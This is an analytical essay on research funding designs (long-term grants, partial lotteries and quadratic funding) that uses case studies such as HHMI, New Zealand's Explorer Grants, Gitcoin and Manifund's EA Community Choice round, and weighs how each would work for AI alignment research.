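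They found that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and moved further from their old topics. One would expect both more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks.

The comparison can't correct for any promise that HHMI's judges may have noticed but earlier papers did not reveal. HHMI scientists also had more money and a famous name behind them, which may attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues measured the program's overall effect, so their results can't separate the effect of patience from that of generosity.

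An example with invented numbers shows why patience might matter. A researcher can do safe work that yields one useful paper a year, or spend two years on an idea with a one in five chance of a result worth 15 ordinary papers. Over five years, safe work yields five papers. Trying the idea first and then returning to safe work yields the equivalent of six papers on average, three from the idea and three from the remaining years. But if the funder wants a paper every year, a researcher who tries the idea has nothing to show after the first year and loses the grant. A sensible researcher would therefore do the safe work, even though the funder would prefer the gamble.

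This applies most directly to theoretical alignment research. Vanessa Kosoy was reluctant to publish anything without theorems, and on a string of six-month grants she would have had to produce something presentable twice a year. Mark Xu and Paul Christiano worked on the ELK problem for nine months and mainly concluded that no simple trick would solve it. A funder should count that as progress, but it would look like little in a renewal application.

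Longer grants may not be enough to encourage risk-taking by people without secure jobs. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academics in a nationally representative survey how a hypothetical grant, with its length and size varied at random, would change their research strategy. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Most independent alignment researchers have nothing like tenure. An extra year of funding may only postpone the moment when they need a safe result to show the next funder, so HHMI's lenient first review and winding-down money seem as important as its five-year term. People may behave differently with a real grant, however.

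Myers and Tham also found that longer and larger grants made academics less concerned with speed, which they take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. Some alignment funders may not want that effect. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within three years has little use for a theory that will take six, and would sensibly put more money into quick experiments. A funder who thinks current methods will fail on more capable systems has a stronger reason to pay for slow work now, because nobody can speed it up later.

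Long grants also need careful selection. Supporting one theorist at $100,000 a year for five years costs $500,000, as much as about 160 of BlueDot's rapid grants, and a bad choice ties up the money for the whole period. HHMI chose people with strong records in an established field, and few young alignment theorists have such a record. A small fast grant can help them build one by paying for a few months of work, which also lets a funder see how they work before making a longer commitment.

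Researchers also have to believe the promise. HHMI had an endowment of billions of dollars, so its scientists could expect it to be there in ten years. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted nine years but ran short of money several times, and OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Researchers who doubt that a funder will survive to the end of a five-year grant will plan as if the grant were shorter and choose less risky projects.

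## Grant lotteries: New Zealand, Switzerland and the British Academy

Fast grants save reviewers time by giving them less to read, and partial lotteries do so by drawing lots among good proposals instead of ranking them. Supporters of lotteries argue that reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, and that applicants and reviewers waste a lot of time trying to influence or produce a ranking.

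### How much reviewers disagree

For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between applications rather than from other things, such as who reviewed them. For a single review, differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29%, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application usually received raised this to between 50% and 65%. Reaching 75%, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

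Choosing better reviewers would not help much. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, and subject specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Some disagreement is useful, since people with different knowledge notice different strengths and flaws. But a funder that averages three or four scores cannot be confident that the 30th-ranked proposal is better than the 31st.

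Reviewers are better at recognising weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the poorer applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the top-scoring ones only 33% to 35% of the time. This is the main reason for combining a quality check with a draw.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews how well scores near the cutoff predict results. Researchers who re-ran an Australian competition with different random selections of reviewers found that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of the 2,705 applications won every time. At the American heart institute, the panels' ranking of 6,873 grants predicted little better than chance which ones would lead to a highly cited paper. But that test covered only funded grants,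 so it doesn't show how well panels reject bad applications.

### What applying costs

The grantmaking.ai round had $1 million to give away and drew 581 applicants, 33 of whom won grants. If each applicant spent ten hours applying, at $50 an hour, their time was worth $290,500 in total, or 29 cents for every dollar awarded. The 548 who got nothing account for $274,000 of that, though some of them will have improved their plans by writing them down.

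Each applicant still had a good reason to apply. The average return was $1,721 for $500 of work, so a risk-neutral applicant would have been willing to spend up to 34 hours applying. If everyone had spent that long, the applicants' time would have been worth as much as the donor gave away.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. A researcher has a project of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal has a better chance, η, but costs more time, *c*. Writing recovers a share *k* of that time by sharpening the researcher's ideas, and winning may also bring a private benefit, *v*₀, such as a promotion. The researcher chooses the strength that makes this as large as possible:

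(*v*₀ + *v*) × η − (1 − *k*) × *c*

The funder wants to maximize the value of the projects it supports, minus the value of the science that researchers could have done while writing proposals. Proposals help it choose because, in the model, a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than about a poor one.

The table uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative figures, which do not come from data. Project values run from 0.25 to 1, with good projects rarer than poor ones. The table assumes that researchers recover a third of their writing time and gain no private benefit. It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, to keep the arithmetic simple.

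| Per funded project | Contest, 45% win | Contest, 15% win | Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Value of time wasted on writing | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

When a contest becomes more selective, it picks better projects, but the waste rises faster than the value. In the lottery, one qualifier in three wins, so qualifying is worth a third as much as a certain grant and researchers spend a third as much time on it. Three times as many people write proposals for each grant, so the waste per grant is the same as in the contest that funds 45%. The lottery wastes less time than a more selective contest, but the projects it funds are less valuable on average.

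If there is only one award and reviewers judge perfectly, the effort wasted on proposals equals the value of the project, so the contest has no net benefit. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste, because researchers gain less from polishing a proposal that a panel can't judge precisely. The private benefits of winning increase it, and can make a very selective contest a net loss. Those benefits may be large for independent researchers, who often need one grant to help them win the next.

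Gross and Bergstrom had no direct evidence comparing the two systems. Their result depends on applicants writing less when a draw decides the outcome, which New Zealand's experience gives some reason to doubt.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots for its Explorer Grants in 2013, before any other major government funder. A grant provides NZ$150,000, about US$100,000, for up to two years of work on an idea that could transform its field. Applicants send six pages without their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and whether it is workable. Proposals with at least two yes votes receive a random number in a spreadsheet, and the council funds them in that order until the money runs out.

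The draw mattered less than the publicity suggests. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that panels rejected 308 of 394 applications between 2013 and 2019, and that 56 of the remaining 86 won funding. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every proposal the panels passed. An applicant's chances depended mostly on the votes of three people, which are about as unreliable as any other small set of reviews.

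Liu and colleagues surveyed the applicants, and 126 of 325 replied. Of these, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Support was 78% among winners and 44% among people whose proposals the panel had declined. Several supporters said the draw was fair only if the proposals in it were about equally good.

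Three quarters of the applicants surveyed said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent applying, while 16% said they had spent less time and 5% more. The median application took ten days. If that was typical, applicants spent about 70 working days for every grant awarded.

Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants still worked hard because they had to convince the panel first. The model would also predict only a modest saving here, since about two thirds of those who qualified won. But the survey doesn't support the idea that adding a draw to an ordinary application process will save applicants much time.

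### Switzerland's tie-break

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a lottery only where its reviewers can't separate proposals. It tried this in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers from 2018 to 2020 and then, as Research Professional News reported, extended it to all its schemes. According to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, the foundation ranks proposals and works out how far down the list its money will go. If the cutoff falls within a group of proposals of the same quality, it may draw lots among them.

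Heyard (2021) describes a statistical model for deciding which proposals belong in that group. It estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a funder can afford 30 of 100 proposals. The top 24 are clearly above the funding line, but the estimates for the next 14 are too uncertain to place them above or below it. The funder would fund the 24 and choose six of the 14 by lottery.

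In simpler lotteries, where every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, a weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. The Swiss system avoids this because outstanding proposals never have to rely on luck. But applicants still write full proposals and reviewers still rank them all, so the draw saves little except argument about borderline cases. The foundation has never presented it as more than that. According to the University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, the foundation says it does not aim to replace peer review with chance.

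### The British Academy's trial

The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, made a bigger change in 2022, when it began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners from the roughly 60% that pass.

The figures below come from the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), except for the row on all non-white scholars, which comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*.

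| | Before the lottery | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in a round | about 600 | over 1,100 |
| Asian or Asian British scholars | 13% of applications, 11% of awards | 19% of applications, 17% of awards |
| Black or Black British scholars | 3% of applications, 2% of awards | 4% of applications, 3% of awards |
| All non-white scholars, after four rounds | 25% of applications, 19% of awards | 35% of applications, 34% of awards |
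| Scholars outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or independent | 85% of awards | 87% of awards |

The lottery seems to have changed who applied more than it changed any group's odds of winning. Asian scholars' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. For non-white scholars as a whole, the gap shrank from six points to one, which suggests that the draw removed some bias, though these are interim figures. The trial had no control group, so other changes over the same years may explain part of the increase.

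Applications rose, so the lottery didn't put people off, but more people spent time applying. The academy wanted to reduce the burden on its assessors, who now have nearly twice as many applications to check. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it was too early to know what the research had produced.

### Drawing lots before the proposals are written

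A German foundation for innovation in higher education saves applicants' time by holding a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied the foundation's 2024 round, which had a €50 million budget. Applicants submitted 6,033 summaries of up to 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of them. It then received 461 full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 to fund.

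Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, and that it would have cost €13.1 million without a draw, allowing for applicants who might not have gone on to write a full proposal. The 68% saving is probably too high, because it relies on applicants' own predictions of whether they would have written one. Applicants reported spending about six hours on even the short summary, and their collaborators nearly five more. If those averages held for everyone, the 6,033 summaries took about 64,500 hours, almost twice as many as the 461 full proposals.

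Applicants were evenly divided on whether they preferred this system to an ordinary one. Most thought it reduced their workload but was less fair and would lead to worse projects. The reviewers, who saw only proposals selected by the draw, found the quality about what they had expected.

In the example of 581 applicants, the same change would cut the total cost from $290,500 to about $44,000 if each applicant wrote a one-hour summary, reviewers removed the weak ones, and only the 33 people drawn spent another nine hours on a full plan. But reviewers would have only a page to judge, and would have to be willing to cancel a grant if the full plan turned out to be poor.

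### What lottery winners produced

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has made the most direct comparison between drawn and reviewed projects. Its "Experiment!" scheme gave up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. From 2017 a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number from a drum containing every proposal the jury considered good enough. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications and that the two groups produced similar numbers of patents. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports similar effects on careers and later funding.

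The result supports the claim that reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, at least for speculative research. But each group was small, and the share of projects that publish something is a crude measure. The jury might have picked more of the few projects that matter most without raising that share.

Austria's 1000 Ideas programme also draws lots among proposals that a jury has judged worth funding. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the programme's projects with those on the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. Citations varied more among the 1000 Ideas projects, as expected if the programme took bigger risks. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre, the lead evaluator, also reports that applicants' earlier citations mattered less under the lottery and the novelty of their work mattered more.

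The lottery may not have caused the wider spread, because the programme also hides applicants' names, gives small grants and tells people that failure is acceptable. Few proposals reached the draw, so Vingre and colleagues treat their findings on its effect as indicative only. The fund commissioned the evaluation.

New Zealand's draw allows a different comparison, between winners and qualified applicants who lost. Across 88 researchers followed for nearly four years on average, winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and had 6% more citations. The estimate for papers is uncertain, consistent with anything from a third fewer to 39% more. Because the draw was random, this is a fair test of the money's effect, but it cannot show whether reviewers would have chosen better. Some losers may also have found funding elsewhere.

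### If reviewers can pick the best

Wang's own research gives the best evidence against choosing at random. He took 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which of them a funder should pick if it had a few extra places. To compare several ways of choosing, he looked at how often other researchers later cited the papers.

Filling extra places with the rejected papers that had the highest average scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points when the places equalled 10% of the papers accepted each year, and by 10.7 points when they equalled 1%. Reviewers' scores therefore contain useful information even about rejected papers.

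The comparison makes lotteries look worse than they would in practice, because Wang drew from all the rejected papers, including the worst, while funders normally draw only from proposals that have passed a check. He could find citation records for only about 70% of the papers, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan. Still, this is the closest evidence to alignment research, much of which appears at the same kind of conference, and it suggests that funders should not ignore large differences in scores.

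Wang also tested whether one reviewer's enthusiasm predicts how well a paper does. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang found that papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than papers picked by lottery, after he controlled for their average scores. This is evidence against part of the method used by Fast Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both give weight to lone supporters. But Wang measured average citations, and the founders of both programs hoped to find the rare project that does extremely well.

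A funder can use scores in a lottery by funding the clearly outstanding proposals first, as the Swiss do, or by giving better proposals more tickets. Gross and Bergstrom found that such tiered lotteries fall between a contest and a simple draw in both the value of the projects funded and the time wasted.

### Cheap tickets

In a lottery, a poor proposal that passes the check has the same chance as the best one, whereas in a ranked competition it would have almost none. This makes it worthwhile to send many mediocre proposals, particularly now that an AI model can write one in minutes.

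Suppose a funder has 33 grants of $30,000 and 91 good proposals in the draw, so each has a 36% chance. If 100 fluent but empty proposals also enter the draw, each good proposal's chance falls to 17%, and about 17 of the grants, worth over $500,000, go to the empty ones. A panel that ranked all 191 proposals might have put most of the empty ones at the bottom.

AI also weakens the assumption in Gross and Bergstrom's model that a strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a weak one, though this affects ordinary competitions as much as lotteries.

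A lottery does make one defence quicker, because the funder needs to check only the people it draws. It could spend half an hour talking to each of 33 winners about their plan, and draw a replacement for anyone who can't explain it. That would take about 17 hours, compared with more than 290 for all 581 applicants. Funders would also have to confirm each applicant's identity and limit them to one entry, which could be difficult with applicants in many countries.

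### Does a drawn grant carry less prestige?

In Austria, 22% of grantees and 30% of unsuccessful applicants said that a grant awarded partly by lottery does less for a researcher's reputation. About half of each group thought a lottery made low-quality projects more likely.

Gerhard Fischerauer, a professor who received a Volkswagen Foundation grant, said nobody at his university cared whether a grant had come through the draw. Dagmar Simon, one of the scheme's evaluators, attributed this to the foundation's high reputation and thought people would probably have viewed a smaller or less well-known funder differently.

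This matters more for independent alignment researchers than for professors, because many lack the credibility of a university post. A small new fund that drew lots would give its winners money but not much of a recommendation. It could partly make up for this by publishing, with their permission, the names of everyone who passed the check. New Zealand already tells applicants who lose the draw that their proposal was "fundable but not funded". A researcher could show that to the next funder, while someone who narrowly loses an ordinary competition usually has nothing to show.

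Less prestige would also have an advantage in Gross and Bergstrom's model, because researchers would have less reason to put excessive effort into winning grants if universities stopped treating them as proof of merit.

### A lottery for alignment research

The main alignment funders have people make the final choice instead of drawing lots. The grantmaking.ai round came close to a partial lottery, since its reviewers endorsed 91 applications and could fund only 33, but the reviewers also chose which 33 to fund.

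A quality threshold would be harder to run in alignment than in New Zealand's health research because alignment is a small field, and reviewers would recognise many proposals even without names. New Zealand's applicants also mentioned this problem. Hiding names would help newcomers, but reviewers would lose the track records they use to judge whether someone can do the work. A reasonable compromise would be to judge the idea without the name, and check whether the applicant can do the work only after the draw.

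The reviewers should include people from outside the group that already judges most grants, or the draw will include only proposals that group likes. With about three reviewers per proposal, scores would still be unreliable, so the threshold for entering the draw should be low. Reviewers agree most about which proposals are weak, and with a strict threshold they would effectively decide who gets funded, as happened in New Zealand.

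An alignment lottery would need a few yes-or-no screening questions: whether the problem is relevant to alignment, whether the method could give an informative answer, even a negative one, and whether the applicant can get the computing and access to models that the plan requires. There should also be a veto for projects that might do harm, for example by making AI systems more capable or by publishing ways around their safeguards. The veto matters more here than in health research, where a useless project wastes only its grant.

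Such a lottery would suit small grants to people with little track record, where careful ranking would cost more than it was worth. It would not suit a grant of several million dollars to a research group, because the funder can afford to review applications closely and there are too few applicants for a draw to make sense.

A lottery would also let the field test its grants fairly. In a round like grantmaking.ai's, the reviewers could have funded the ten applications they liked best and drawn the other 23 grants from the remaining 81. Comparing the 23 winners with the 58 losers two years later would show what the money had achieved, though one round would reveal only a large effect. If 30% of the losers had published something useful, the funder could probably detect a rise to 60% among the winners, but not a rise to 45%. Several funders would have to run similar draws and combine their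 results to measure anything smaller.

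## Quadratic funding: Gitcoin and the EA Community Choice round

Quadratic funding can do without the reviewers that lotteries still need to decide which proposals are good enough, because a fixed formula divides the sponsor's matching money according to what many donors give.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed the formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people need. A public good is something people can use whether or not they paid for it, such as free software or published research. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that depends on a lot of free software. Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl are economists.

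### The formula

To find what a project receives, take the square root of each gift, add the roots together and square the total. With gifts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the funding *F* is:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots of their donations add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

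The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 researchers use a free software tool that is worth 2√*F* dollars to each of them when it has *F* dollars of funding. One more dollar of funding is worth 1/√*F* dollars to each researcher, or 100/√*F* dollars to all of them together. Funding should increase until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of total benefit. This happens at $10,000, when the tool is worth $200 to each researcher.

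Ordinary donations fall far short of this. A self-interested researcher stops giving when another dollar for the tool is worth less than a dollar to them personally, so donations stop at a total of $1. Under the quadratic formula, when 100 people give equal amounts, an extra cent from any of them adds about a dollar to the tool's funding. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a cent to them. At that point, another dollar of funding is worth a dollar to the 100 researchers combined, so funding reaches the best level.

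Buterin and colleagues prove that this also works when donors differ. Each donor stops giving when their personal benefit from another dollar of funding equals the square root of their gift, divided by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar of funding brings the donors a dollar of benefit in total.

The table compares four ways of funding the tool. In the half-strength version, which Buterin and colleagues suggest for sponsors with limited money, the project receives half the amount given by the formula plus half the sum of the gifts.

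| Rule | Donors give | Sponsor adds | Tool receives | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | $1 | $0 | $1 | $199 |
| Dollar-for-dollar matching | $2 | $2 | $4 | $396 |
| Quadratic, half strength | $50 | $2,500 | $2,550 | $7,550 |
| Quadratic, full strength | $100 | $9,900 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

### Where the assumptions fail

With the match at full strength, the sponsor in this example pays $99 for every dollar that donors give. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost when the sponsor's budget is limited. In the example, halving the strength of the match cuts the tool's funding by about three quarters, because donors also give less when their gifts attract less matching money.

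Most sponsors divide a fixed pool in proportion to what the quadratic funding formula would give each project, which changes how donors should behave. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the method could help donors with different favourite projects cooperate on one they both like. A commenter on *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* doubted this, and a numerical example supports the doubt.

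Suppose Xena and Yusuf have $100 each. Xena's favourite project is A and Yusuf's is C. Both think a dollar for project B does 80% as much good as one for their favourite, and neither values the other's favourite at all. If both give to B under the full formula, B receives $400, which is worth $320 to each of them. If Xena switches to A, A and B receive $100 each with no match, which is worth $180 to her, so she stays with B. Now suppose the sponsor has a fixed pool of $200. If Xena switches, A and B each get half the pool and end up with $200, which is worth $360 to her, so she switches. Yusuf then does better by moving to C. Each ends up with a result worth $200 instead of $320.

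The proof also assumes that each donor counts only their own benefit, but people who donate to alignment research usually do so for everyone's sake. If each of 100 donors values the benefit to the whole world, the formula counts the same benefit 100 times, and with unlimited matching the donors would keep giving until the last dollar did only a cent's worth of good. A small matching pool has the opposite effect, reducing funding, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

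Donors also have to know what a project is worth to them. The 100 researchers know how useful their software is, but a donor reading a proposal for new interpretability research has to guess. The errors in independent guesses might average out, but donors who can see one another's gifts may copy them, as expert reviewers may when they read one another's comments.

Donors have a further reason to follow the crowd, because a gift attracts more matching money when the project already has many donors. If two donors give *a* and *b*, the project receives (√*a* + √*b*)², which is *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*). The sponsor pays the 2√(*ab*), and with more donors it pays the corresponding amount for every pair. A new $1 gift to a project with 100 donors of $1 forms 100 new pairs and attracts $200, while the same gift to a project with ten such donors attracts $20. A donor who thinks the two projects are equally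 good should therefore choose the more popular one.

This is how the formula is supposed to work when donors fund a tool they all use, since each extra dollar benefits more people. But when donors are trying to judge research, the formula magnifies whatever made the project popular.

### False accounts and collusion

Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can tell donors apart. If it can't, one person can pose as many donors, which is called a Sybil attack. Someone who gives $100 from one account attracts no match. If the same person splits the money evenly among 100 false accounts, the project receives $10,000, the same as if 100 real donors had each given $1.

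With a fixed pool, the fraud takes money directly from honest projects. Suppose the pool is $9,900 and the only project has 100 real donors who give $1 each, so it receives the whole pool. If a fraudster adds a project with 100 fake donors of $1 each, the two projects split the pool equally, and the fraudster receives $4,950 after spending $100.

Identity checks make it more expensive to split a donation among fake accounts. Splitting $100 evenly among *n* accounts brings the project 100*n* dollars under the full formula, so each additional account is worth $100. A check deters the attack only if a false identity costs more than that. If the matching pool is small, each account is worth less, and a cheaper check may be enough. Gitcoin, the platform that has used the formula most, built a tool called Passport that scores donors on the accounts and credentials they can show.

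Identity checks don't stop real people from colluding. A hundred friends could each give $1 to a project that spends the money on them, and each would get back $100. Two project leaders can also gain by trading donations. If each gives $100 to their own project, neither project attracts a match. If each splits the $100 evenly between the two projects, both projects receive $200. Many people would see this trade as ordinary mutual support.

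One defence is to discount the match for donors who keep supporting the same projects. The match is calculated for each pair of donors, so the sponsor can limit what each pair attracts in total. Suppose it multiplies each pair's match by 10/(10 + *T*), where *T* is the number of dollars the pair would otherwise attract across all projects. Two strangers who each give $1 to the same project would attract $1.67 instead of $2. Two allies who each give $1 to the same 20 projects would attract $8 instead of $40.

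This works against allies who cooperate repeatedly, but it does little against someone whose 100 false accounts each give once to one project, because the accounts look like 100 unconnected donors. It can also penalise honest agreement. Alignment researchers who read the same forum and attend the same conferences will often support the same projects, and shared opinions are hard to distinguish automatically from collusion.

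### Gitcoin

Gitcoin raises money for the free software and other shared resources that Ethereum depends on, and it used quadratic funding in 23 numbered rounds. Large donors still provided much of the money in the third round. According to Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), 477 people gave $163,279 to 80 projects, and sponsors added $100,000, or about 61 cents for every dollar donated. Nearly half of the donated money came from four gifts, one of $37,500 to Lighthouse and three of $12,500 each, including one to the charity Black Girls Code. About half of the rest came from gifts of $1,000 to $10,000.

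A large gift attracts no match by itself, but it attracts a lot when the project also has small gifts. The square root of $37,500 is about 194, so a gift of that size adds as much to the sum of square roots as 194 gifts of $1. Under the full formula, a project with 100 donors giving $1 each attracts $9,900 from the sponsor. Adding one gift of $37,500 raises the match to about $48,600. A wealthy donor can therefore direct a good deal of the sponsor's money by giving to a project that already has many donors.

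The sums later grew. One former Gitcoin executive credits the quadratic funding that the platform pioneered between 2018 and 2021 with $70 million in "outcomes". In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues put the total distributed by Gitcoin and two other schemes, Optimism and Octant, at over $150 million. They also argue that after six years of experiments nobody had settled the basic questions of when to distribute the money, whose preferences should count and how to measure the results.

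Gitcoin's *Case Studies* describes how a $50,000 grant helped the founders of 1inch build a service that has since handled over $250 billion in cryptocurrency trades. Another grantee, Austin Griffith, left his job to build free tools that introduced thousands of developers to Ethereum. Gitcoin picked these cases because they went well, and a trading service with customers might have found investors anyway. Griffith's tools are closer to the public goods that quadratic funding is meant to support, since many people benefit from them and few have a reason to pay.

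Research attracted less money. Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Round Retrospective* (2024) reports on a round that gave $38,750 to 16 research projects, about $2,400 each. Donations declined, which the organisers linked to the lack of an open-source software round to anchor the event. If so, some research projects had depended on donors who came for the software. The organisers also drew lessons about minimum thresholds for matching and the transparency of "cluster matching", which discounts groups of donors who give alike. Each defence against collusion makes the formula harder to explain to a project that got less than it expected.

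Gitcoin has since moved away from relying on quadratic funding. A retrospective on its 24th round, published in its *Case Studies*, finds that quadratic funding alone was not enough to pay for deep infrastructure, the technical work that most users never see. Gitcoin dissolved its grants division, Grants Lab, in mid-2025 and requested a $1.05 million budget for 2026. Its 2026 strategy rules out a return to costly grant cycles. The strategy puts the combined treasury and matching pool at about $20 million, more than the $12 million at which the market then valued all of Gitcoin's own tokens. By the second quarter of 2026, Gitcoin was building a consumer product meant to draw people away from their screens.

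Falling cryptocurrency prices and Gitcoin's own management may explain some of this. Still, Gitcoin has more experience with quadratic funding than any other organisation and now treats it as one method among several. The weakness it found when using quadratic funding for infrastructure would probably be worse in alignment research, because Ethereum users at least use the infrastructure, even if they don't see it.

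### The EA Community Choice round

Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 on projects serving the effective altruism (EA) community. Its *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* explained that a few grantmakers made most funding decisions and probably missed local knowledge. An anonymous donor provided $200,000, half for community members to give away and half for the matching pool.

Anyone in the community could claim $100. Manifund added $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, including organising a local group, working full-time for an EA organisation and already having a Manifund account, so the most involved people could direct $800. A person who gave $800 to one project had about 2.8 times (√8) as much weight in the formula as someone who gave $100. Manifund gave out the money first come, first served, and one commenter reported that it ran out within hours, which favoured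 people who were following closely. People could also add their own money. Manifund's page for the round lists 340 participants.

The theory applies even less well when donors give away someone else's money. In the proof, a gift shows how much a donor values a project because the donor could have kept the money. Participants in this round could not keep what they claimed, so their gifts showed which projects they preferred but not whether any project was worth the cost.

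Manifund's matching rule also differed from the original. Under the original formula, the sponsor pays the difference between the squared total and the gifts, so a project with a single donor gets no match. Manifund announced that the match would be proportional to the squared total itself, so one person giving $800 would score 800, while eight people giving $10 each would score 640. Manifund also let people donate to their own projects if they disclosed it in a comment. If it applied the rule as announced, someone with an $800 allowance could give it all to their own project and collect a share of the pool with no other supporters.

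Few people seem to have done this. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (2024) describes how Arepo and an unnamed partner shared one $600 allowance and kept notes on their choices. Arepo saw that most participants gave nothing to their own projects, while a few gave them their whole allowance. Both partners disliked this, and Arepo thought it destroyed the information that made the exercise worthwhile.

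Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, was relaxed about fraud because he trusted the community, the sums were small, nobody could withdraw the money for personal use and all donations were public. He planned to rely on what people said about themselves, with quick checks that they existed and some monitoring of new accounts. For a larger round, he suggested making people put in $10 of their own, which they would lose if they had lied. He agreed that collusion was a general problem with quadratic funding and mentioned Buterin's proposal to limit the match for each pair of donors, but had no plans to use it.

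Commenters disagreed about what counted as collusion. One thought trading token gifts between projects would seem harmless to most people but corrupt the result, and wanted Manifund to set clear rules. Another had assumed such trades were basically fine if both people cared somewhat about each other's projects. Manifund matched gifts with no discount for trades, so a clear rule would have been worth writing.

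In another exchange, one commenter advised people to divide their donations in proportion to each project's effectiveness. A second showed that this advice fails with three donors who have $1 each and a $3 pool. One donor supports B, another supports C, and the third likes A and B equally. If the third donor gives the whole dollar to B, B receives $2.40 from the pool. If the donor splits it evenly, A and B together receive only $2.32. The first commenter replied that the advice holds when the pool is unlimited, but it fails there too, since A and B would receive $4.00 in total without the split and $3.41 with it.

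### Where the matching money went

According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account, 54 projects received $99,230 of the $100,000 pool. The table lists the four largest payments and some to other projects that matter for AI safety or are well known.

| Project | What it does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue | $24,628 |
| Act I | experiments with groups of people and AI models | $14,830 |
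| Connect For Animals | a platform for ending factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | education about factory farming | $10,071 |
| 80,000 Hours | careers advice | $2,566 |
| MATS | training for alignment researchers | $1,501 |
| Giving What We Can | promotes giving to charity | $918 |
| PauseAI local groups | stipends for volunteers | $703 |
| WhiteBox Research | a fellowship in interpretability | $575 |
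| AI safety reading group at metauni | discussion of papers | $64 |

The top four projects received 64% of the money, and half of the 54 projects received less than $500. Support was less concentrated than the payouts, because a match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors when everyone gives the same amount. Lightcone's match was about 16 times MATS's, which would take only about four times as many donors if all donations were equal.

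Well-known organisations did not always do well. Lightcone took a quarter of the pool, but 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and MATS, which are also prominent in this community, received little. Donors may have thought these three already had enough money. Arepo and his partner gave Giving What We Can only a token amount because it was comparatively large. The payments alone don't show how much of a project's support came from its quality and how much from its skill at rallying supporters.

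Act I was the only project among the four largest that studied AI directly. According to its Manifund page, people and several AI models talk in shared chat channels so that members can observe how the models behave together in a less constrained setting than a laboratory test. Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (2024) says that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave the project $32,000. The post doesn't say whether this gift counted towards the match. If it did, it added as much to the sum as about 18 people giving $100 each, and may be a large part of why Act I came second.

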